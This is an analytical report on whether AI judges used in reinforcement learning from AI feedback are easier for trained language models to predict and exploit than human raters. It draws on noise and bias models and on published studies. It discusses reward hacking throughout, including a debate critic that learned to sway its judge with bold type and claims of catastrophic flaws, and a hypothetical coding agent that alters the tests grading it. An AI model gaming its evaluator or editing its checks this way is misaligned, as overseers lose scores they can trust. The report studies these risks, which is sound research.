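# Whether AI judges are easier for trained models to predict than human raters

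## What changes when a language model replaces the human rater?

In reinforcement learning from judgements, a language model answers requests, an evaluator scores the answers, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Until about 2022, the judgements came mostly from people paid to compare answers. Developers have since handed a growing part of that work to other language models, which are faster and cheaper. Their judgements may also be easier to predict, and a model that can predict its evaluator's mistakes can earn reward by exploiting them instead of by doing good work.

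In each round of training, the model being trained, called the policy, writes several different answers to a request. The evaluator gives each answer a number, the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the better-scored answers more probable and the worse-scored ones less probable. In GRPO, a common algorithm for this, only the differences between rewards within the group of answers affect the adjustment. If all the answers get the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that request, which is why *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) tracks how often AI judges give tied scores.

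During training, the policy receives only numerical scores, and training strengthens whatever behavior raises them. Sometimes the policy raises its scores by exploiting the evaluator's errors instead of doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. Brown-Cohen and Kenton write in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind post of August 2026, that convincing an AI judge is often easier than solving the task.

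### Three ways to supply the score

The oldest arrangement starts with human labels. People see a request with two answers and mark the better one. Because they cannot do this for every answer that the policy will produce in training, developers collect a stock of comparisons and fit a second network to it, the reward model, which takes a request and one answer and outputs a single number. The usual fitting rule is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) applies to comparisons of websites. It ties the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ of two answers to the chance that a rater prefers A:

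$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the network scores A one point higher than B, raters should choose A about 73% of the time, and if it scores A two points higher, about 88%. Fitting adjusts the network until these percentages match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The policy then trains against the network, without further ratings from people.

When a language model replaces the human rater, it does the labelling and everything after that stays the same. Anthropic introduced the idea in 2022 with Constitutional AI. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) recounts that a model in that system compares two answers under a written list of principles. The system used AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness, so it could not show how the two sources compared. At Google, Lee, Phatale and colleagues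 (2024) compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They gave a large model instructions, a text and two candidate answers, and used the probabilities it assigned to the replies "1" and "2" as the label, which could therefore be 0.6 to 0.4 instead of a choice of one answer. The order of the candidates affected the result, especially with smaller labelling models, so they ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results. They then trained a reward model on these labels, a step they describe as a form of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another.

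People liked the policies trained on AI labels and human labels about equally for summaries and helpful dialogue. For summaries, they preferred the AI-label policy to the starting model 71% of the time and the human-label policy 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. In a separate test of harmlessness, they rated 88% of the AI-label policy's answers harmless, compared with 76% of the human-label policy's. Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

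These results gave AI labels credibility, but they provide little evidence about how predictable AI judges are. Human evaluators did the final scoring, which would not have revealed mistakes that people and the labelling model share. Lee and colleagues also report that their labelling model matched human choices on summaries 78% of the time, slightly above the 73–77% agreement between people. However, the 78% comes from comparisons on which the human raters had been confident, so it overstates how well the model matches human choices.

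Direct judging drops the reward model and uses an AI judge's score for each answer as the reward during training. In the version used by Lee and colleagues, the judge rates an answer from 1 to 10. The reward is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one and rescaled to run from −1 to 1. They dropped the reward model because its scores become less trustworthy as training proceeds. It learns from answers the policy gave at the start, and the policy's later answers look less and less like those. With a judge of the same size, annotators preferred summaries from direct judging to those from training with a fitted reward model in 60% of side-by-side comparisons. On helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, yet the trained policy had a 66% win rate over its starting point.

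A judge that skips the fitting can still judge some answers badly. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* cites a finding that AI judges of harmfulness can perform close to chance on the unusual material from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful output).

| Arrangement | Source of the judgements | What the policy trains against | Where repeatable errors come from |
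| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human labels, fitted | People, beforehand | Reward model | Leanings that raters share; errors of the fit |
| AI labels, fitted | AI judge, beforehand | Reward model | The judge's leanings; errors of the fit |
| Direct judging | AI judge, during training | AI judge | The judge's leanings |

The top row matters most for this report's question. A policy trained "on human feedback" is scored by a network fitted to people's past choices, and that network gives the same answer the same score every time. Comparing human and AI evaluators is therefore in large part comparing two models, one of which was trained on people's labels for this purpose. The human equivalent of direct AI judging would be a person scoring every answer as the policy writes it, which almost nobody can do at the scale of modern training.

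### Why developers moved to AI judges

A program can score some tasks, for example by checking the answer to a sum or running the tests on a piece of code. Brown-Cohen and Kenton call these tasks crisp. Fuzzy tasks, such as writing well or producing code that others can maintain, need judgement, and people can no longer supply it in time. A single attempt by an AI agent, a model that works through a long task with tools, can run to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and they call fast human judgement of such attempts "hopelessly impractical". Their best guess is that current AI systems will supply the rewards used to train the next generation, while people design the rules of judging and audit the results.

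Cost is an older reason for replacing human raters with language models. Another is that people struggle to evaluate complex behaviour from systems that outperform them, as *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) describes AI judges as widely used, both for assessment and for producing the labels that developers use to train reward models. This is a description by practitioners, not a count, and the leading laboratories publish little that would make a count possible. Prompted judges have not replaced reward models. According to *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, a reward model trained on enough labels from the right domain can be more accurate than a prompted judge and cheaper to run.

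### Human labels with machines behind them

Some ratings that are supposed to come from humans now come from AI. In September 2026, Cox (2026) reported in 404 Media's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that contractors who help improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for letting AI do the work. Some of them were assigned to rate ChatGPT's answers. A longer account of the same reporting, International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, quotes a worker who said that colleagues use AI "all the time", on projects that can involve more than 10,000 people. The evidence comes from internal documents and a few anonymous contractors, so it shows that the practice occurs but not how often. Mercor, which supplied some of these workers, says it forbids the practice and removes those it catches. According to Futurism, a Mercor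 spokeswoman had also told the *Wall Street Journal* that some contractors were using AI to rate AI output.

Some studies have estimated how often people use language models for work similar to rating. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had noticed answers written by a language model, and the survey cites earlier estimates that roughly a third of such workers use one. The share may be lower among raters who only click on the better of two answers, since asking a chatbot saves them less effort. Reviewing a scientific paper is closer to rating, because a reviewer must reach a verdict and defend it. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) uses labels from a detection tool that marked 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026, a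 large machine-learning conference, as AI-generated.

A language model's tendencies can affect labels even when human raters still make the final choice. In an experiment with 410 annotators, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) showed some of them a language model's suggested labels, which they were free to reject. Those who saw the suggestions worked no faster, but they felt more confident and their labels moved towards the model's.

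AI judges also inherit some preferences from human raters. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) notes that many of these judges learn from large commercial models, which themselves rely heavily on human annotation.

### Quality, bias and noise

A simple model helps to keep the issues apart. Suppose that every score an evaluator gives is a sum:

score = quality + bias + noise

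A score is meant to measure quality. Bias is a repeatable error in the score, and noise is the part that changes when the same evaluator, or another of the same kind, judges the answer again. If an answer deserves a 6 out of 10 but the evaluator tends to add a point for neat headings, it will get about 7 with headings, perhaps 6.5 one day and 7.5 another. The extra point is bias, and the variation around 7 is noise.

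Noise is easy to measure by repeating the judgement. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had two small AI judges score each answer three times under identical instructions, and it kept the resulting consistency figure separate from agreement with people. Bias is harder to measure because finding which way an evaluator errs requires a reference standard, meaning a trusted verdict to compare with its score. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns against treating a high reliability statistic as proof that a judge is good. Where no correct answer exists, experimenters often use a stronger AI judge as the standard, as *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) does, so their findings hold only relative to that judge.

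An evaluator is predictable to the extent that someone can forecast its verdicts from the answer alone. Quality and bias both depend on the answer, so a forecaster could in principle predict their effects, but not the effects of noise. Suppose two evaluators' scores vary by the same total amount, and noise accounts for 10% of the variation in each. Quality accounts for 80% and bias for 10% in the first evaluator's scores, and these shares are reversed in the second's. If the parts vary independently, a perfect forecaster could explain 90% of the variation in either evaluator's scores. However, a policy that learns to raise the first evaluator's scores will mostly have learned to give better answers, while one that learns to raise the second's will mostly have learned to exploit its bias.

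A policy can exploit a judge's bias if the bias varies with something the policy controls, such as length, tone, layout or a claim to have checked the work, and if triggering it is easier than improving the answer. Predictability alone is not a fault in an evaluator. Anyone who can do arithmetic can predict an arithmetic answer key, but the only way to score well on it is to get the sums right. A uniform bias is harmless too. If a judge takes two points off every answer, the deduction cancels when GRPO compares answers within a group.

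Noise in an evaluator's scores slows the discovery of its biases but doesn't hide them permanently. Noise pushes scores up as often as down, so it averages out over many answers, while the bias remains. Suppose that scores vary randomly by about one point and a certain phrase earns an extra tenth of a point. The random error in an average of $n$ scores is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ points, so after about 400 scores the phrase's advantage is twice as large as the random error and becomes detectable. Training runs use far more judgements than that; *Codifying the Judge* relabelled 20,000 pairs of answers just to fit small reward models.

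Human raters differ in their personal tastes, such as whether they like bullet points. Across a large pool, these differences largely cancel and act as noise for the policy, so only the leanings that most raters share survive as bias. When one AI judge scores everything, its particular tastes don't cancel. Adding more AI judges may help less than adding more people would. In a small study of legal reasoning, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found that three AI judges agreed with each other far more than three human annotators did, yet each tracked the average human score only weakly. That looks like low noise with a shared bias, although an average of three people who disagree is a shaky standard.

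A reward model fitted to human ratings averages over the raters, which reduces noise. But the number of labels is limited, and where there are few, a handful of careless or eccentric choices can shift the reward model's score for a whole type of answer. A contractor who told 404 Media of sometimes choosing at random was adding noise to the labels. Any of that noise left after the reward model is trained remains in its parameters as a fixed error, which a policy can find.

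### Two meanings of prediction

"The policy predicts its evaluator" can describe two different processes. In the weaker sense, training gives the policy habits that happen to suit the evaluator. The policy tries many phrasings, and the ones that score well become more frequent until its writing matches the judge's preferences. This can happen without the policy having any internal representation of the judge. In a likely example, Brown-Cohen and Kenton's debate experiments trained one model to criticise another's solutions before an AI judge, and the critic began to use bold type, capital letters and claims of catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. Selection for high-scoring critiques is enough to explain this behaviour.

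In the stronger sense, the policy represents the evaluator and reasons about it. During a task, it might work out that an automatic check will run at the end, consider what that check can detect, and plan accordingly. Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe a possible case in which a coding agent realises that it can alter the tests that will grade it.

A habit takes many scored answers to form and tends to persist under a new evaluator with different preferences, at least until further training gradually removes it. A model that reasons about its evaluator could change its behaviour as soon as it was told of the replacement, and could exploit a weakness it had only read about. Biased scores are enough to produce habits, but reasoning also requires information about the evaluator, which the model could get from its training text, the task in front of it or experience of earlier scores.

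### The case for each answer

One argument that AI judges are easier to predict is that a single judge with fixed parameters scores every answer. Its preferences aren't averaged with those of other raters, so every score provides information about the same set of errors. The model being trained may also come from the same family as the judge or have learned from much the same text. In the dialogue experiment by Lee and colleagues, it began as an exact copy of the judge. Such a model could begin training better able to predict the judge's mistakes than those of human raters.

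Those who doubt that AI judges are easier to predict can reply that training on human feedback also produces a fixed reward model, whose errors grow as the policy moves away from the answers the reward model was trained on. People also share biases, which the reward model reproduces. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimisation will find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, and that would include a reward model trained on human labels. With an AI judge, developers can at least revise its written instructions and have it judge the same answer a thousand times to look for errors. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models agree less with people on tasks where people agree less with one another, so an AI judge's errors may not be peculiar to machines.

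## Are AI judges' verdicts more regular than human ones?

How predictable an evaluator looks depends on whether one tries to predict single verdicts, average verdicts or mistakes. A single verdict might be one rater's preference for answer A on a given occasion, while an average covers a pool of raters or many repeats of one AI judge. Single verdicts matter least when training a policy, because training uses many thousands of them and their noise averages out.

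Noise limits how well anyone can predict a single verdict. Let $V$ be the variance in scores that comes from the answers themselves, through quality and bias, and let $N$ be the variance that comes from noise. For an average of $m$ independent verdicts, a perfect forecaster can explain at most this share of the variation:

$$\frac{V}{V + N/m}$$

If $V$ and $N$ are equal, the ceiling is 50% for one verdict, 90% for an average of nine and 99% for an average of 99.

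There is a similar limit on how well anyone can predict a human rater's choice between two answers. In the summary comparisons of Lee and colleagues, people agreed with each other 73–77% of the time. If two raters agree 75% of the time, the best possible forecaster will predict one rater's choice correctly between 75% and 85% of the time. The figure is 85% if raters split about 85 to 15 on every comparison, and 75% if they are unanimous on half the comparisons and evenly split on the rest. This limit doesn't apply to predicting the average of the pool of raters, which a reward model fitted to human labels learns to imitate. Disagreement among human raters therefore protects them from being predicted less than it seems to.

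Most studies measure only how well someone can predict an evaluator's verdicts. This doesn't show how well they can predict its mistakes, because an evaluator with good judgement is predictable too.

### Scatter in scores

*Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) directly compares human and AI reviews of papers submitted to the ICLR conference in 2024. People wrote 27,857 reviews, GPT-4o wrote as many for the same papers, and Llama 3.1 70b wrote 27,834. Each review rates a paper's presentation, soundness and contribution from 1 to 4 and gives an overall score from 1 to 10.

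Kitch and Shah measured how far the three marks determine the overall score. They looked for the mapping from marks to overall score with the smallest average squared error, requiring only that a higher mark never lower the predicted score. Because only 64 combinations of marks are possible, the result is close to a list of the average overall score for each combination. The remaining error comes from reviews with the same marks but different overall scores.

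That remaining error was 1.251 for people, 1.139 for Llama and 0.321 for GPT-4o. The 95% interval for each figure is at most about 0.04 wide, so chance can't explain the differences. GPT-4o's error was about a quarter of the human figure. Llama's was 91% of it, even though one model wrote all the Llama reviews and different people wrote thousands of the human ones. Using one model for every case evidently doesn't guarantee regular scores.

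The scatter affects how quickly a policy could discover a bias. Imagine that one group of answers contains a certain phrase and another group doesn't. An experimenter who wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference $b$ between the groups' average scores, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, needs roughly this many verdicts in each group:

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{b^2}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the scores within a group. The 16 is $2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2$, rounded, where 1.96 and 0.84 are the margins, in standard errors, needed to meet the two requirements. The table treats Kitch and Shah's errors as variances and assumes a bias of half a point.

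| Reviewer | Squared error left by the best mapping | Typical error, in points | Verdicts per group to detect a half-point bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 1.251 | 1.1 | 80 |
| Llama 3.1 70b | 1.139 | 1.1 | 73 |
| GPT-4o | 0.321 | 0.6 | 21 |

Detecting a bias of a tenth of a point takes more verdicts, about 2,000 per group from people and 500 from GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning doesn't use significance tests, but if the time a policy needs to find a bias scales in the same way, the scatter in human verdicts would make the search about four times as long but wouldn't prevent the policy from finding the bias.

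Even the factor of four may be too high, because it is based on absolute errors. If GPT-4o used half as much of the scale as people do, its squared error would be a quarter of theirs. A feature that earns half a point from a person would then earn only a quarter of a point from GPT-4o, and detecting it would again take about 80 verdicts. Kitch and Shah note that GPT-4o's marks for the separate criteria covered a truncated range. Training can also undo such compression. GRPO in its usual form divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation, which stretches a narrow scale out again, so noise matters relative to the spread of the scores.

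AI judges seem to use a narrow range of scores. Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, had people and AI judges score three chatbots' answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. The human raters were drawn from 15 paid data workers in India who regularly use chatbots. The AI judges' scores were very stable but bunched together. The workers' scores varied more and responded more to nuances of language, completeness and small factual differences. Some of the extra variation in the workers' scores therefore reflected real differences between the answers, and a trained model could have exploited that part only by improving its answers.

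Another problem is that Kitch and Shah compared a crowd of people with one model at a time. Some reviewers are stricter than others, and Kitch and Shah's mapping treats this difference as error. But when one reviewer compares two answers, their strictness applies to both and cancels out. Variation across a crowd therefore overstates the noise in one person's comparison.

Comparing a group of people with a panel of different models is fairer than comparing it with a single model. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) took 1,600 news summaries that eight people had rated from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance, and had 17 openly downloadable models rate the same summaries. For each panel, they fitted a statistical model that allows for how strict each rater is. Its typical error was only slightly larger for the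 people (0.89 points) than for the AI judges (0.83). The AI judges were small models, with at most 14 billion parameters, and they varied in ability, so a panel of leading models might look more uniform. Still, much of the apparent regularity of AI judges may come from the usual practice of using only one.

Finally, the mapping starts from the reviewer's own marks, while a trained model controls only the text. GPT-4o's overall score could be predictable from its marks even if the marks were not predictable from the paper. Kitch and Shah's figures are best read as measuring how consistently each reviewer weighs its own opinions.

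### The same judge, asked again

An AI judge often doesn't repeat itself, even though its parameters are fixed. Language models usually choose each word at random according to the probabilities they have computed, so two runs on the same answers can end in different verdicts.

*Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) examined Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares two models' answers to a fixed set of prompts. Rerunning the benchmark with nothing changed altered 21.2% of the outcomes for individual prompts. Different people disagreed at a similar rate, 23–27%, in the experiment by Lee and colleagues, although the tasks differ and the comparison is rough. The overall Arena-Hard score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points on a rerun, compared with up to four points when the judge was replaced.

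*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, also reports stable averages. GPT-4o mini judged 200 items per task ten times, and the 95% intervals for its mean scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, narrow enough to separate good models from bad ones but not models ranked next to each other. So a judge whose individual verdicts look erratic can still give a policy a steady average to optimize for.

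AI judges' unsteady verdicts are concentrated in certain tasks. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models changed about 14% of their verdicts on average across 29 tasks, but almost none on many of those tasks. Each judge had eight tasks with rates above 20%, mostly in coding, writing and reasoning, and the highest rate was 56%. A plausible explanation is that the two answers in those tasks were about equally attractive to the judge.

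If the unstable comparisons are the close ones, they are also where a small bias changes the odds most. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a stylistic feature that adds 0.2 points to an answer's score raises its chance of winning from 50% to 55%. If the answer already has a 95% chance, the same feature raises it only to about 96%. As a policy improves, its answers to a request may become more alike in quality, which would make more of its comparisons close.

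How much an AI judge's verdicts vary between runs depends heavily on the judge and the task. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that Qwen 3, the most reliable judge it tested on the conversational benchmark MT-Bench, gave the same verdict on all three runs in 61.3% of cases. When Qwen 3 rated summaries, its scores were highly consistent for coherence and factual consistency but not for fluency. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, two much smaller judges scored answers from 0 to 100 and gave 97.3% and 92.3% of them exactly the same score on all three runs.

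Developers can also remove much of this noise. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. *The Coin Flip Judge?* set it to 1, which keeps the model's own probabilities. Cong and colleagues set it to zero, so each judge always chose the most likely next word. In their direct-judging experiment, Lee and colleagues averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by its probability. A policy trained with this reward gets something close to the judge's average verdict from a single judgement. Some variation remains if the judge writes out its reasoning before scoring, because different reasoning can lead to different probabilities.

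*Behind Aggregate Scores* hypothesizes, but does not test, that noise in individual AI verdicts may do lasting harm when those verdicts are used to train a reward model. Its reasoning is that reward models learn from the unstable verdicts on single comparisons, not from the stable aggregate.

The equivalent test for people would show the same rater the same pair of answers some weeks apart. Studies more often report agreement between different people, which depends on both how consistent each person is and how similar their tastes are. The rate at which an AI judge repeats its verdict when rerun is therefore not comparable to the rate at which two people agree, even if the percentages are similar.

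### Forecasting verdicts from the text

A more direct approach is to train a predictor on an evaluator's past choices and test how well it predicts new ones. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, did this for GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all models from 2025. They collected 27,734 pairs of answers from three public datasets of human preferences, left out requests with an objectively correct answer, and had each model choose the better answer in every pair.

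They then turned each request and answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the text's meaning. A small neural network learned to predict the judge's choices from the embeddings. The network compressed the information it used into 32 numbers, and a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, made the final prediction from features derived from those numbers.

The predictor is scored by AUC, the area under a curve that plots the rate of true positives against the rate of false positives. AUC is the chance that the predictor gives "second answer wins" a higher probability for a random pair in which the judge chose the second answer than for a random pair in which it chose the first. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Wedgwood and colleagues reached 0.81 for GPT-5.1 and about 0.84 for the other two judges.

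*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest human counterpart. It studies seven preference datasets, including the three that Wedgwood and colleagues combined. In one of those three, LMArena, visitors to a website vote between two chatbots' answers. In the other two, Community Alignment and PRISM, raters held conversations about values with language models. To estimate how well the preferences in each dataset could be predicted at best, Movva and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model on it as a reward model.

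Both groups also tried a more transparent predictor. It used a sparse autoencoder, a network that recodes its input so that only a few features are active at a time. The autoencoder described the difference between two answers with 32 features, which it found without using any verdicts. A logistic regression then estimated how much weight the evaluator gave each feature.

| Whose choices | Pairs of answers | AUC from the 32 features | AUC from the stronger predictor |
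| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 (Wedgwood and colleagues) | Three datasets combined | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Three datasets combined | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Three datasets combined | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| People (Movva and colleagues) | LMArena | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| People | Community Alignment | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| People | PRISM | 0.67 | 0.72 |

Human choices were slightly more predictable than AI judges' choices with the transparent features, but clearly less predictable with the stronger predictors. One interpretation is that human preferences in these datasets are fairly simple but noisy, so a few features capture most of what is predictable. AI judges' preferences would be more complex but less noisy, so better predictors would keep improving accuracy.

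Movva and colleagues' reward model predicted held-out human choices on Community Alignment with 68.6% accuracy, and a larger version with 8 billion parameters reached 68.7%. Since the larger model gained almost nothing, the remaining error probably lies in the labels.

The table is not a controlled comparison, and several differences favour the human figures. Movva and colleagues fitted a separate model to each dataset, so it could adapt to that group of raters. For PRISM, they kept only comparisons between each rater's best-ranked and worst-ranked answers, which should be easier to predict. Their strongest predictor was also much more capable than a small network that takes embeddings as input. The AI judges were still easier to predict, which suggests that the difference is real.

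However, the figures for AI judges may be too high. Wedgwood and colleagues trained the network on 80% of the pairs and later trained the regression on 80%, but they don't say whether both steps held out the same pairs for testing. If the splits differed, the regression was tested on many pairs that the network had already learned from. The group also had human choices for every pair but reported AUCs only for the models.

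A single verdict from one strong AI judge is probably easier to predict from the text than one from a person drawn from a pool. Neither group compared an AI judge with the pool's average, though, and that comparison matters more for training. A proper test would average many human verdicts on each pair, then train the same predictor once on those averages and once on an AI judge's choices.

Wedgwood and colleagues also compared the judges' choices directly. The models agreed with one another on about 82% of pairs and with the human raters on about 70%. Noise in the human labels could account for most of this gap, though the judges may also share tastes that people lack, perhaps because they learned from similar text. Suppose a judge matches the majority view of a human pool 82% of the time, as often as it matches another judge. If a randomly chosen person departs from that majority 15–20%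 of the time, independently of whether the judge does, the judge will agree with that person on only 69–72% of pairs. Agreement of 70% with single human labels is therefore weak evidence either way about whether the judges share errors.

### What people have in common

Human raters' choices are more regular than their disagreements suggest. Movva and colleagues found that only about four of the 32 features are active in a typical comparison. Yet a weighted sum of the features achieves 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing on average across five datasets, and 93% on LMArena.

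The features also correspond to reasons that people give for their choices. Some Community Alignment raters had written explanations, which the sparse autoencoder never saw. For 60.4% of 5,000 explanations, at least one active feature matched what the rater had written, compared with 33.3% for inactive features picked at random. An AI judge decided what counted as a match, so both percentages depend on how loose its standard was, but a loose standard is less likely to explain the difference between them.

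How well a linear rule works depends on the dataset. On HH-RLHF, a set of conversations that Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants, the 32 features achieve only about 30% of the reward model's improvement. Groups can also have opposite preferences. Flippant jokes make an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely on HH-RLHF. A forecaster therefore needs to know which group is judging, while a policy can learn that group's preferences without this information because its rewards already reflect the labels used in training.

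Individual raters differ from their group less than one might expect. Community Alignment records who made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could estimate how much each feature's weight varies from person to person. The weight on whether an answer uses paragraphs or bulleted lists varied almost twice as much between raters as the weight on any other feature. Most raters preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

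The researchers then tried to predict particular raters. They first learned general weights from people who had rated few conversations. For each person who had rated many, they used up to 16 of that person's conversations to adjust the weight on paragraphs and lists, then tested the adjusted predictor on the rest. This raised AUC by at most 1.1%, though the researchers acknowledge that adjusting every preference at once might do better. In this test, knowing who the rater was added little to knowing what raters in general liked. Most of what a predictor can learn about these people is the preferences they share, which remain when a reward model averages across raters.

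People also combine their opinions in regular ways. Kitch and Shah applied their method to 332,349 hotel ratings from 2019, in which guests gave one to five stars for the whole stay and for six aspects of it, including cleanliness and service. They fitted a single mapping from the aspect scores to the overall score on four-fifths of the ratings. It predicted the overall score in the remaining fifth with a typical error of about 0.47 stars, even though nobody had trained the guests to weigh the aspects alike.

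The pattern in 75,859 reviews from ICLR 2026 was less simple, but reviewers still shared it. One extra mark on a criterion raised the overall score by about 0.4 points when a paper's other marks were low and by about 1.2 points when they were high. In half the reviews, the overall score was within about 0.8 points of the one predicted by the common mapping from marks to scores, on a scale whose permitted scores are two points apart. Some of this regularity may not be human, because the detection tool in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* marked many of that year's reviews as AI-generated.

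### Forecasting the mistakes

A judge can score consistently and still agree only weakly with human raters. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, the two judges that repeated their exact scores so often, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, rated 300 answers by a very small language model, and nine people rated the same answers. The judges' scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.275 and 0.340, respectively, so they shared about 8% and 12% of their variation with it.

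Human noise can't explain this discrepancy, because the nine people's scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. Part of it was a harmless uniform bias, since Llama's scores were 23 points too high on average. The rest varied from answer to answer and recurred on every run. A policy trained against such a judge could raise its scores without making its answers much better in human eyes. However, human agreement this high is unusual for open-ended answers, and both judges are weak by current standards, so the study illustrates the danger but doesn't show how common it is.

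Stronger judges can also disagree with people in a systematic way. Wedgwood and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 pairs of replies from Reddit forums for legal and academic advice, using users' votes as the measure of human preference. The model agreed with the voters only about 30% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Someone who knew the votes could therefore have predicted GPT-5.1's choices with about 70% accuracy by always picking the reply that voters liked less. These disagreements need not be errors by the judge, because Reddit votes are a poor measure of good legal advice.

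Cong and colleagues came closest to forecasting where AI judges have trouble. They used a many-facet Rasch model, a tool from educational testing that separates the quality of a piece of work from the habits of those who mark it. For summary $i$, rater $r$ and criterion $d$, it sets the odds of a score of $c+1$ rather than $c$:

$$\log\frac{P(c+1)}{P(c)} = \theta_i - \rho_r - \delta_d - \tau_c$$

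Here $\theta_i$ is the quality of the summary, $\rho_r$ the strictness of the rater, $\delta_d$ the difficulty of scoring well on the criterion, and $\tau_c$ the difficulty of that step up the scale. The fitted model gives an expected score for every rating. When the actual ratings are far from the expected ones, something about that summary has led raters to score it unusually. Cong and colleagues call the average distance between actual and expected ratings residual hardness, and they computed it separately for people and for AI judges.

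The two panels agreed moderately about which summaries were good, with a correlation of 0.37 between their quality estimates. They agreed much less about which cases were hard, with a correlation of 0.145 across the 6,400 combinations of summary and criterion. Checking facts against the source article was harder for the AI judges, while judging coherence was harder for people. A case counted as hard if its difficulty was above the panel's median. By that measure, 75% of the factual-consistency cases were hard for the AI judges and 51% for people. For coherence, the figures were 35% for the AI judges and 57% for people.

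Of the 6,400 cases, 1,494 (23%) were easy for people but hard for AI judges, close to the 25% expected if the two kinds of difficulty were unrelated. The researchers tried to identify these cases from crude properties of the text, such as its vocabulary, its length, how much it compressed the article, and how many digits and negations it had. Their predictor reached an AUC of 0.63 overall and 0.72 for relevance. So even a simple program can partly predict which cases will be hard for these judges but easy for people, without interpreting the summaries' meaning. A language model in training has far richer information about its own text and might do better, although this experiment didn't test one.

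The forecast is not enough for reward hacking. Residual hardness measures how far ratings scatter around an expected score, so a case can be hard even when the judges' average is right, and a bias that all 17 judges share may not show up as hardness. The measure also doesn't distinguish errors in a policy's favour, which are the only ones it gains from, from errors against it.

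## Which biases of AI judges can a trained model use, and do people share them?

Researchers have documented many biases in AI judges, but a trained model can exploit only those it can trigger, which rules out one of the best known. Even when it can trigger a bias, if human raters reward the same feature as strongly as an AI judge does, replacing them with the judge gives the trained model nothing new to exploit.

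### Why position bias is of little use to a policy

An AI judge that compares two answers may favour one because of its position, whether first or second. Experimenters measure this by showing each pair in both orders, so that a judge unaffected by order would pick the first answer 50% of the time. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges this way on MT-Bench, including models released as late as March 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of verdicts for the first answer differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points, GPT-5.4's by 8.3 points and Qwen 3 8B's by 19.2 points.

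Even a large position bias gives a policy nothing if the order is random. In the comparisons by Wedgwood and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second answer 61% of the time. Suppose it compares a policy's answer with an equally good one. The policy wins 61% of the time in second place and 39% in first place, so its overall chance is

$$\frac{0.61 + 0.39}{2} = 0.5$$

If a judge favors the second of two answers, the policy can't exploit that bias, because nothing it writes changes the order. If the developer always puts the policy's answer second, against a fixed comparison answer, every answer in the group gets the same help, which largely cancels in GRPO. The bias can't arise when a judge scores one answer at a time, as in the direct-judging experiment by Lee and colleagues.

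Position bias makes a judge less sensitive to other differences between answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer with a 0.2-point advantage normally wins 55% of comparisons. If the judge picks the second of two equal answers 90% of the time, the same advantage wins only 52%, averaged over both orders. Real improvements and stylistic tricks both lose most of their effect, so the bias slows training much as noise does. Position bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), so the judge loses the most sensitivity where training most needs it.

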